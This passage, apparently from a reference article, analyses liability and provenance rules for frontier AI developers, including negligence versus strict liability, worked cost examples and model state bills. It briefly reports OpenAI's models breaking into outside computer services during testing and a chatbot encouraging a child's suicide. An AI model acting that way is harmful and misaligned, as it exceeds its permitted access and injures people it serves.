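# Liability and provenance requirements for highly capable AI systems

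## What liability and provenance rules are, and how they are meant to oversee developers

Liability rules for artificial intelligence (AI) decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. Provenance rules make it possible to tell which system produced a text, an image, a copy of a model or an action on a computer network, and whose system it was. Advocates of both want to use them to oversee the companies that build highly capable systems. Liability makes a company bear the financial cost of the risk it creates, using provenance as evidence of who created that risk.

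*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls for both liability and provenance rules. It is an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter is best known for its call to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It also says governments and developers should establish dedicated AI regulators, tracking of powerful systems and computing hardware, auditing, certification, public funding for safety research, and "liability for AI-caused harm". The same list includes watermarks and other records of provenance, so that people can tell real content from AI-generated content and trace leaked models. A watermark is a hidden signal that a detector can recognise. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by early May, but these are weak evidence of support for any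 particular liability law because, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the text with a few outside experts and the other signatories first saw it when invited to sign.

Only four words of the letter concerned liability. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) gave more detail. It called for strict liability, meaning liability for harm however careful the defendant was, for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems likely to serve critical functions. (A general-purpose system has many possible uses that its developer did not individually choose.) The paper also called for joint and several liability where a developer had authorised the deployment that caused the harm. This lets the victim collect the whole loss from either the developer or the business that deployed the system, and the two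 settle their shares afterwards.

The institute's reasoning does not quite match its proposal for strict liability. It wanted a financial cost for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence, the ordinary fault-based form of liability. Strict liability also makes diligent developers pay for harm they cause.

### Making the developer carry the risk

Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever injured her, even if they had no contract. Its main goals, according to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), are compensation and deterrence. Overseeing developers through lawsuits depends mostly on deterrence. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), American legal scholars in the mid-twentieth century, drawing on economics, had already set out to use tort suits to make corporations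 pay for the costs they impose on others.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) applies the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train or control the most capable general-purpose models. Such a company collects the revenue from a new model while other people bear part of the risk. Economists call a cost that falls on others a negative externality. When the company considers another month of testing, it counts the lost sales but ignores most of the injuries the testing would prevent. Liability makes the company pay for those injuries, which gives it a financial reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

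Much of the theory's appeal is that no official has to know which precautions those are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes how much developers know that outsiders do not, such as what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) summarises earlier economic research, which found that developers tend to be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The people who operate a system can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the gap between the developer's knowledge and theirs grows.

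Weil uses a comparison with climate change to explain why he prefers lawsuits to a tax. A tax suits carbon emissions because anyone can measure a ton of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI he expects the reverse. Nobody can measure how much risk a given training run adds, but the resulting harms will probably be concentrated, and traceable "(though not perfectly so)" to a system and the people behind it. If harms turn out to be hard to trace, the comparison loses its force, and provenance rules are in effect an attempt to make them traceable.

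Liability is supposed to influence developers before anyone sues. Weil stresses that the expectation of having to pay, not the eventual award, shapes companies' decisions. He bases this on economic theory, not on observing how AI companies have behaved.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also starts from the fact that developers know the most about their systems. He expects the threat of liability to discourage them from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, even though it gives them a reason to use the knowledge they already have. If an internal test uncovers a hazard, the record of it shows that the company knew, and a company that never runs the test has no such record to hand over. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of tort liability for AI developers, but he thinks no change to the liability rules could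 adequately solve this problem.

### What an injured person has to prove

Whether a developer faces the cost depends on what a claimant can prove in court. Suppose, for example, that a frontier developer trains a language model. A software firm pays for access, trains the model further on medical texts and sells the result as an assistant for pharmacies. A pharmacy chain puts the assistant on its website. A customer asks whether she can take two drugs together, the assistant tells her she can, and she ends up in hospital.

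The value chain includes everyone involved between the model's training and the harm. Here, that means the developer, the firm that modified the model, the company that deployed it and the customer who used it. If the customer sues the developer for negligence, she has to prove four things.

- Duty: the law required the developer to take care not to cause her this kind of harm.
- Breach: the developer took less care than was reasonable.
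- Causation: the breach led to the injury, and by a sufficiently direct and foreseeable route.
- Damage: she suffered a loss that the law recognises.

Duty is the easiest element to establish in her case, because she was physically injured. Other claims can fail for lack of a duty. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. He argues that the consumer would recover nothing from anyone under existing American negligence law, because the duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm arises only in narrow circumstances.

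Breach is harder to prove. Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his research, that the claimant has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and "don't build the system" does not count. The customer would therefore need to show something like a missing test or warning, and the developer holds the records of its tests. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove breach but still has to prove causation and damage.

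Provenance matters for proving causation. Suppose the software firm switches between several developers' models according to price, and nobody kept a log of which model wrote each answer. The customer has a screenshot of the answer and may have a good claim against the pharmacy chain. But she cannot show whose model wrote the answer, so her case against any one developer fails before the court considers whether that developer was careful.

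### Outputs, models and actions

Provenance here means a verifiable record of where something came from. The 2023 letter mentioned tracing synthetic content and leaked models. The spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software, has added a third thing to trace, the agents' actions.

The Future of Life Institute recommended research funding and common standards for AI outputs (text, images, audio and video), so that a reasonable person could tell whether online content is synthetic or digitally altered. It cited scams that already used cloned voices. A label that meets this standard protects the person who receives such a call, but it does much less for someone who wants to sue. To support a legal claim, the label or the record behind it has to identify a particular developer or deployer.

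A model is the set of numbers, called weights, that a system learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run it. In early March 2023, someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released only to approved users. Meta still did not know who had done it when the Future of Life Institute published a paper that April. The institute therefore urged governments to require watermarks in models themselves, which developers can add by writing information into the weights or by training the model on special trigger data. The stated purpose of these watermarks is to let developers take legal action against leakers. This protects developers, but overseeing them requires a trace that an injured outsider can follow from the harm back to the company. An open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download, run and alter, has no leaker to catch, so it is more useful to trace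 who changed the model after its release.

An AI system's actions often leave no file to mark. The institute noted in 2023 that new plug-ins let ChatGPT order food and book travel. Tracing an agent's mistaken payment, database deletion or break-in requires logs and identifiers that the developer, the deployer or the service on the receiving end has kept. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), such tracking is useful beyond lawsuits because it also produces evidence of malicious use and helps people notice malfunctions.

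Tracing a harm to a company has little effect if the law places no obligations on that company. Even if the pharmacy assistant's logs are perfect and identify the exact version of the model, the developer does not have to change anything if it owes the customer no duty. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that any contract between the original developer and a firm that builds on its model can also affect which of them bears the risk of liability.

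Liability also depends on provenance, even before any harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A developer that expects only one victim in ten to identify it will treat the risk as far smaller than it is. Better tracing increases the damages a careless developer expects to pay, which strengthens its incentive to invest in safety even if no victim ever files a claim.

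### Approval beforehand, payment afterwards

Under licensing and prior approval, a developer needs someone else's approval before it goes ahead, and the regulator can refuse even if nobody has been hurt. Liability instead leaves the decision to the developer and holds it responsible for the result, while provenance rules do not forbid anything by themselves. The Future of Life Institute also recommended prior approval. It wanted accredited outside auditors to certify high-risk systems, including general-purpose ones, before deployment, and governments to make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment.

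Weil prefers liability partly because he doubts that agencies can write good rules for frontier systems, which they understand less well than the companies that build them. Prescriptive rules are good at spreading established safety practices, he argues, but poor at making companies look for new ones, and nobody yet knows which practices would suffice for the most capable systems. He concedes that a court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves no working legal system, and that no one can claim compensation for some harms, such as political disinformation. He would use direct regulation to fill some of these gaps.

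Ramakrishnan instead gives priority to prior regulation, and calls a strong system of it urgent. Government bodies or neutral experts would check that developers are investigating the risks of their models. This answers his own worry about liability rather well, because an outside examiner with legal powers can require a test that a company would prefer not to run. Weil's doubt about whether the examiner would know which test to ask for remains.

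### Why general-purpose systems strain the scheme

Courts usually limit liability to harms that the defendant could foresee. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), this limit on liability leads to a general reluctance to hold the creators of general-purpose systems liable for downstream harms when the systems have substantial lawful uses. An insulin pump maker can list most of the ways its pump might injure a patient. The developer in the pharmacy example sold access to a model that also drafts contracts and writes software, and it may never have heard of the pharmacy chain. But a harm can be foreseeable even if nobody planned for it. A company that sells a language model to anyone can guess that some customers will build medical tools, and a court has to decide how specifically the company must have been able to foresee the harm.

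The number of companies involved adds to the difficulty. With a task-specific system, one firm often chooses the data and builds the model. General-purpose systems involve more specialised roles, and the boundaries between them are unclear. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* warns that working out who did what will make litigation longer and more expensive. This is hardest on the claimant, who can usually least afford it.

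Bengio and colleagues report that a model spreads what it has learned across billions or trillions of parameters, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. This also makes it harder to assign liability, and provenance does not help with the problem. Perfect logs would show that the customer got the advice to combine the two drugs from the developer's model, but not whether the fault lay in the original training, the software firm's medical texts or the way the pharmacy chain set up the assistant.

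Tort, contract and criminal law already apply to AI companies, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harms from general-purpose AI. They are unsure because harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, particularly while companies keep much of their risk management private, and because responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that work with less human supervision add to the uncertainty.

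A year after the institute's open letter, Aguirre (2024) put the complaint more strongly in *The Pause Letter*, writing that companies faced "little-to-no legal liability" when people misused their systems to hurt others. This overstates American law, since Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence clearly applies to AI developers. The claim is more plausible as a description of how rarely developers had to pay in practice.

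English lawyers have since taken a more confident view. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The legal statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It concludes that English law can largely cope without a special regime for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (July 2026). The statement is guidance, and the courts may disagree with it.

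This conflicts with the Safety Report less than it seems to, because a legal system can have an answer to every dispute and still leave the loss with the victim or the deployer, while the incentive theory works only if the developer pays. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's finding that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee. But according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce also reasoned that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely an English court is to find its developer liable for what the system does on its own.

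## Choosing when a developer must pay: negligence, defect or strict liability

The customer in the pharmacy example may lose her case against the developer because she cannot prove that it was careless. Lawmakers and courts can change what she has to prove. Under negligence, she must prove that the developer took unreasonably little care, and under product liability, that its product was defective. Under strict liability in its plainest form, she must prove only that the system caused her injury.

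Negligence is the only one of these that clearly applies to American AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan. Courts judge care partly by what the rest of an industry does. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung noted in Lawfare in 2024 that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, complains that following them is usually enough to escape liability. He expects that OpenAI would owe nothing if it ran all the standard tests before releasing a model and someone then bypassed the safeguards to carry out a massive scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak.

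Under product liability, a defect can lie in production, design or warning. A production defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a corrupted copy of a model's weights, and the maker must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. A design defect affects every copy. The pharmacy customer might argue that the model's design was defective because it had no filter for dangerous drug combinations. She might also argue that there was a warning defect because the developer should have told the software firm that the model was unreliable on drug combinations.

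Under New Jersey's current product liability statute, a claimant must show that a defect made the product unfit, unsuitable or unsafe for its intended purpose, according to the National Law Review. The maker can defend its design by showing that no practical and technically feasible alternative existed. This makes a design claim similar to a negligence claim, since both usually depend on whether the developer should have done something differently.

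Several proposals would apply the defect standard to AI. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*). The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would do the same for frontier models in state law. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive already covers software, but Ramakrishnan points out that no American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Product liability also depends on commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover harm from stolen weights, many open-weight releases or models that a developer uses only internally.

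### How the standards change a release decision

Suppose a developer expects to earn $70m by releasing a model that has a 10% chance of causing $1bn of harm to other people. A $40m safeguard would cut that chance to 5%. Assume for simplicity that the $70m is the whole benefit of the release, that the developer could pay $1bn, and that a developer found negligent pays for all the harm.

The safeguard costs $40m and reduces expected harm from $100m to $50m. A court that compares the cost with the $50m reduction will find it unreasonable to omit the safeguard. The table gives the developer's expected profit in millions of dollars.

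| Rule | Release without safeguard | Release with safeguard | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Negligence | −30 | 30 | 0 |
| Negligence, but the court cannot observe the safeguard | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Strict liability | −30 | −20 | 0 |

Under negligence, the developer installs the safeguard, releases the model and expects to keep $30m. If the harm happens anyway, the victims bear the loss because the developer took reasonable care. The release still costs victims $50m on average, so its total value to everyone is 70 − 40 − 50 = −$20m. Withholding the model would be better, but negligence gives the developer no reason to do so. A design-defect claim leads to the same result if the safeguard was the only feasible improvement.

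Weil compares this with a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people on the road.

Strict liability makes the developer pay the remaining $50m in expected damages. Releasing the model with the safeguard now loses $20m and releasing it without the safeguard loses $30m, so the developer does not release it. Unlike a ban, strict liability still allows the developer to release a model that earns enough to cover these costs. If the same model would earn $100m, the developer could install the safeguard, set aside $50m for expected damages and still make $10m.

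Care and the decision to release are harder to separate than the SUV comparison implies. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can cover open-weight releases and carelessly handing over a highly dangerous model, even one with no defect. A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a few trusted organisations and later to the public. A claimant could argue that a reasonable developer would have done so, which would make part of the release decision a question of care. The $70m example leaves out such intermediate options, so it shows the difference between the rules at its largest.

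### When the court cannot see the safeguard

The negligence result depends on the claimants finding out what the developer did. If nobody outside the company can tell whether it installed the safeguard, the claimants cannot prove a breach, and the developer pays nothing either way. It therefore saves the $40m, keeps the full $70m and doubles the expected harm to others, just as it would with no liability.

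Usually a court will learn something about the company's precautions. If *q* is the probability that claimants can prove the safeguard was missing, a developer that skips it expects to earn 70 − 100*q*, compared with 30 if it installs it. It will therefore install the safeguard only if *q* exceeds 40%. In general, *q* has to exceed the cost of the precaution divided by the damages the developer expects to pay if claimants can prove the omission, so more expensive precautions need better evidence.

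Strict liability does not depend on *q*, because claimants do not have to prove that the developer omitted the safeguard. The developer that could earn $100m installs the safeguard even if no court would ever discover its omission, because the safeguard costs $40m and reduces expected damages by $50m.

The more developers keep to themselves, the more serious this difficulty becomes. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, write that many AI labs are not open enough about their safety measures and testing, which makes it hard to verify their claims or establish liability. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about lawsuits over flagrant failures. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, he expects court-ordered disclosure to give the family enough evidence of negligence to reach a jury. He worries more about the cost of reaching a jury, which lowers the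 settlement the family can expect and may stop it from suing.

His remedy is to let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or is clearly less safe than people can legitimately expect, the claimant would not need further evidence of breach. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took care. In the $70m example, a developer that had installed the safeguard could then avoid paying by producing its records. The remedy restores the ordinary negligence result, in which the developer takes care and releases the model.

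A malfunction rule helps victims less in cases of misuse. A model that competently carries out a criminal's instructions may not have malfunctioned in any obvious way, so the victim would still have to prove which safeguard the developer should have had.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil's argument begins with the unpaid $50m in the example, but he also expects strict liability to produce better safety research. He argues that nobody yet knows which safety practices would be enough, so a developer can follow every established one and still release a dangerous system. A negligence rule gives the developer little reason to look for better ones, because a claimant will struggle to show that reasonable care required a method nobody had developed.

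In the $100m version of the example, suppose $20m of new research would cut the remaining chance of harm from 5% to 2%, reducing the expected harm from $50m to $20m. Under negligence, a developer with the original safeguard already expects to pay no damages, so the research would only add to its costs. Strict liability gives the developer an incentive to do the research, because spending $20m would save it $30m in expected damages.

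Weil used this argument against Anthropic in 2024. In a letter about a proposed California safety law, the company suggested that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices and materially contributed to the harm. In the same letter, the company described AI safety as a young field whose best practices were still a matter of original research. Weil replied that a company could then follow the best practices of the day and owe nothing, even though those practices were inadequate, and that the responsible decision would sometimes be to wait until they improved.

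He also thinks courts would find strict liability easier to apply, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. They would still have to decide causation, which may be the harder question when a harm has several contributors.

Weil wants lawsuits at the centre of AI governance, but he would rather have legislatures than judges make the change. A court can announce a rule only when a case reaches it, which may be years after companies made the decisions the rule should have influenced. He was still presenting the proposal in February 2026, in a talk announced in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). His full scheme adds compulsory insurance and punitive damages for harms too large for any company to pay for.

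### Whether frontier AI counts as abnormally dangerous

Judges could impose strict liability on AI developers without new legislation. American law already makes people pay for harm from "abnormally dangerous" (or "ultrahazardous") activities, however careful they were. The usual examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Weil explained to Daniel Filan (2024), in *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that a judge decides whether an activity belongs in this category. Whether a defendant was careless is normally a question for a jury.

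The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, sets two conditions for strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. Many courts still use the older *Restatement (Second)*, which lists six factors: the degree of risk, the likely severity of the harm, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

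Weil considers it clear that training and deploying frontier models is uncommon, because so few organisations can afford the computing power. However, a great many people use the results. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third)* treats electricity supply as a common activity, although few companies do it, because their wires reach most homes. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot that people use at home and at work. But the public is familiar only with using finished models, and the danger may come from training and releasing a new one with unknown abilities. A judge will probably find the activity common if they define it as "providing chatbots", but not if they define it as "releasing a model more capable than any before it".

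The condition about risk is even more open to dispute, as Weil acknowledges. Blasting has a long record of accidents, while much of the concern about frontier AI is over catastrophes that have not happened. The risk must also remain when everyone takes reasonable care, which a terrorist who uses a model to build a weapon does not do. A developer can therefore argue that the risk of misuse comes from the terrorist and not from the activity itself. That defence is weaker if the model acts dangerously on its own while its developer and user are both being careful.

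After OpenAI's models broke into outside computer services during testing in July 2026, Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that advanced models create a risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution fully removes. However, OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards, so the incident is poor evidence about the risk that remains when a developer is careful. Porcaro admits that the argument might not succeed in court, because judges have traditionally based the ultrahazardous category on injuries and property damage, not on stolen data or financial loss.

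Ramakrishnan argues that holding developers liable for everything their models enable would go too far, and he gives two examples of misuse. In one, a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a model makes it much easier to send emails, and a criminal uses it to spread malware. He argues that it would be implausible to make the developer pay in these cases merely because it released a useful tool.

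The existing strict liability doctrine is narrower than the rule the critic attacks. Weil describes it as covering foreseeable harms that arise from an activity's inherent danger, and a court could decide that teaching someone to code is not inherently dangerous. But general-purpose models do so many things that courts would have to make this decision repeatedly, and developers could not be sure of the result in advance.

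### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A legislature can avoid argument over whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by declaring that it is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would do this for the development, training and release of frontier models. Alex Tsalidis wrote it as a template for state legislatures, and the institute published it on 24 July 2026.

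In 2023 the institute justified strict liability by pointing to a lack of diligence, which is a better argument for negligence. The new bill's justification does fit strict liability, because it is that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), adds that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside the developers' labs.

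Liability under the bill starts only when the harm is catastrophic, which means at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state
- property damage of more than $1bn in total over twelve months

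The deaths and injuries can come from one event or build up over any twelve months across all of one developer's models. A chatbot that contributed to 100 separate deaths in a year could qualify if claimants could prove causation in enough of the cases. Because the thresholds are fixed, an accident that kills 99 people and does no other qualifying damage creates no liability under the bill, but one more death makes the developer strictly liable for all the harm. When the harm falls below the thresholds, victims keep any claims they have under existing law.

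The bill applies to companies that develop, maintain or control a frontier model and have carried out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This figure is in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. The bill defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought and can cause catastrophic harm.

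The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, although the institute's summary applies that threshold to each model. Such a company would also be liable for a catastrophe caused by one of its smaller models, if that model was capable enough. The bill would not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model without ever using that much computing power.

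Everyone else is exempt from the new liability, including deployers, firms that build a model into their own products, distributors, cloud providers, suppliers of data and tools, universities and ordinary users, unless they are under common control with the developer. In the pharmacy example, the software firm and the pharmacy chain would be exempt, although the customer could still sue them under other laws. A developer could not avoid paying by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

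For open-weight models, the developer would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model, or a model derived from it, caused within five years of release. The time limit gives the developer an end date for a risk it can no longer control, since it cannot recall downloaded copies. But the copies do not become safer after five years, and a victim in the sixth year might have to prove negligence.

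The bill's wording leaves some doubt even about that. A separate clause makes developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from a frontier model, with no time limit, and the bill does not state that the open-weight rule replaces it. The open-weight rule also refers to "high-capability" models, a term the bill does not properly define.

### New Jersey's chatbot bill

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would apply strict liability to much smaller injuries. It would treat a chatbot as a product and make its provider liable for any injury a user suffers from using it, even if the provider took all reasonable care and had no contract with the user. The National Law Review notes that the bill does not expressly require proof of a defect and leaves unclear whether the defences in New Jersey's current statute would survive. If courts read the bill literally, a claimant would have to prove only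 that using the chatbot caused her injury.

A5607 had not passed either house as of the latest report, in early November. A member introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee approved it on 19 October and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, where it remained. Even if it passes, developers could challenge the liability provision under the First Amendment's free speech guarantee.

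Supporters say that A5607 follows *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a template from consumer and privacy groups drafted with constitutional challenges in mind. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) has nearly the same liability rule but has made less progress. The Illinois House sent it back to its Rules Committee on 27 March, according to the legislature's page for *HB5044* (2026).

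New Jersey's bill, A5607, sets no minimum for harm or computing power. It defines a provider to include any business that makes a chatbot available, so it could apply to the pharmacy chain as well as the developer. California's companion chatbot law excludes bots that only handle customer service, but A5607 has no such exception.

A5607 protects only users. The pharmacy customer could rely on it, but the residents of a town that lost power because of someone else's AI agent could not. The institute's bill would cover the power cut if it was serious enough, but not the customer. The economic argument for strict liability is strongest for the townspeople, because they have no dealings with the developer, whereas a user can at least refuse a product that seems dangerous. A5607 therefore rests more on consumer protection than on Weil's theory. A bystander who suffers a serious but not catastrophic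 injury would gain nothing from either bill.

### Benefits, small developers and uncertain awards

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. Suppose the release in the $70m example is worth another $60m to people who pay the developer nothing, perhaps because researchers use the model to fix security flaws in widely used software. With the safeguard, the release is now worth 70 + 60 − 40 − 50 = $40m in total. Under strict liability, the developer still would not release the model, because it would lose $20m. A negligence rule requires the safeguard and lets the release go ahead.

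Weil would pay the developer for the extra benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes. Any subsidy above $20m would make this release profitable, and the developer would still pay for the harm. He argues that excusing a company from paying for the harm it causes is a badly targeted subsidy, since it helps a useless but dangerous model as much as a useful one.

The reply is sound in principle, but it needs a government that can identify and value these benefits. Weil himself doubts that agencies can write good safety rules, and estimating the wider benefits of an unreleased model is not much easier. Without such subsidies, the choice depends on whether the benefits developers don't capture are usually larger than the harm that remains after reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's objection is more persuasive for models that help defend against attacks than for a slightly better product whose customers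 already pay for most of what they gain.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, reports an objection from Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil's general answer is that liability grows with the risk a developer creates, so a small company with a harmless model should expect to pay very little. A small company whose model could cause $1bn of harm poses the same danger as a large company with such a model, and its size is no reason to leave victims with the loss.

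The institute's bill largely avoids the problem by exempting companies below the computing threshold. A5607 has no such exemption, and a small shop that adds a chatbot to its website may have no lawyers and little insurance. Users harmed by a breach of A5607's privacy and operating rules could also claim their actual losses or $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, Landes quotes lawyer Scott S. Christie, who estimates that claims could reach hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of dollars per lawsuit.

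Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint than small ones. They may earn little from the people who download a model, yet under strict liability they could have to pay for harm that any of those people cause. Many of the benefits of open release also go to others. Ramakrishnan mentions one possible benefit, which is less concentration of power among the largest companies. Strict liability may therefore discourage worthwhile open releases. But an open-weight developer also gives up the ability to monitor use or withdraw the model, so the remaining harm may be larger too. The institute's five-year limit reduces the developer's exposure, but it remains unclear which effect is greater.

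The last common objection is that nobody can predict what a jury will award. Weil told Filan that juries need only be roughly right on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect. In the $70m example, an equal chance of a $500m or a $1.5bn award gives the same expected cost as a certain award of $1bn. This reasoning holds for a company that can survive the larger award. A smaller one may cancel the release to avoid the risk, or ignore the part of the award it could never pay.

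Consistent errors do more damage. If juries awarded an average of $600m for the $1bn harm, the developer would expect a profit of 70 − 60 = $10m without the safeguard and none with it, so it would release the model without the safeguard. That is a worse result than negligence produces when the court can see what the developer did. If awards averaged $1.5bn instead, the developer that could earn $100m would expect to lose $15m even with the safeguard, so it would withhold a model worth releasing.

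## Deciding who answers: developer, modifier, deployer or user

The developer in the $70m example was the only company anyone could sue. The pharmacy customer could sue the company that trained the model, the one that adapted it or the one that put it on a website. Any of the three may argue that she asked her question badly or ignored a warning.

### What each party controls, knows and can pay

The developer chooses the training data, the tests before release and the form in which others receive the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* finds that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to these choices and to the test results. However, Percy and Garcez write that the owners of frontier models only weakly understand the models' new capabilities and limitations, and that businesses with paid access understand them even less. The developer usually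 also has the most money, although a university or start-up with very little can release an open-weight model.

The software firm in the pharmacy example picked the medical texts and knows that people will ask its assistant about drugs. It could test the assistant on a few thousand common drug combinations before selling it. But it never saw the original training data, and it may have few assets beyond the product.

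The pharmacy chain decides which customers see the assistant, what warnings appear and whether a pharmacist checks the answers. It is also the easiest company for the customer to find. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Deployers range from well-insured national chains to single shops. Even within one business, it may be unclear who decided to use the AI. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that employees sometimes set AI agents to work without the IT or legal department knowing.

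Users know what they asked for and how they plan to use the answer. But they can rarely test a model, and few could pay compensation for a serious injury to someone else.

### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

A common rule in the economics of tort law, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, places liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The research mentioned earlier usually identifies the developer as that party, but this can change with the number of businesses that use the model.

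Suppose wrong drug advice causes $200,000 of expected harm a year at each pharmacy chain that uses the assistant. A chain can prevent it for $50,000 a year by checking every answer against a drug database. The developer can prevent it at every chain by improving the model, which costs $2m a year. If only one chain uses the assistant, the chain should run the check, because the developer would be spending $2m to prevent $200,000 of harm. If 100 chains use it, their checks cost $5m a year in total, and the developer can prevent the same harm for $2m. The developer becomes the cheapest avoider once more than 40 chains use the assistant.

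Because a court hears about one injury at a time and doesn't consider the other 99 chains, the chain's $50,000 check looks like the obvious precaution. The developer of a general-purpose model has customers in hundreds of other trades, each with its own hazards, and cannot retrain the model separately for all of them. A crude fix, such as refusing all questions about drugs, would make the model useless to hospital pharmacists. Some precautions only work together. For example, the chain can design a better check if the developer tells it which questions the model tends to get wrong.

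Making the cheapest avoider liable, meaning the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, is a reasonable guide for lawmakers, but it does not settle in advance which company should pay for harm from a general-purpose model. It also achieves little if the liable company could never pay the award.

### The institute's product liability bill

The Future of Life Institute's model bill starts with the developer of a frontier model, who would count as its manufacturer under state product liability law even when only selling access over the internet. Like the institute's catastrophic harm bill, it rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously.

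California already has a rule like the one on autonomy. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*. The law does not decide which company is liable.

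Under the institute's bill, a company counts as a frontier developer if it has carried out a very large training run or if it develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The institute's bill on catastrophic harm requires both. Under the first bill, a firm with little computing power could therefore qualify by controlling an adapted copy of someone else's model. The software firm in the pharmacy example might be a frontier developer or only a distributor, because the first bill's definition of a distributor includes firms that fine-tune a model (train it further) for resale. Each developer that contributed to a model is a manufacturer, including the one that built the original.

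A developer can avoid being the manufacturer by showing that someone else substantially altered the model. It has to prove two things, each to the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not:

- another party materially changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model
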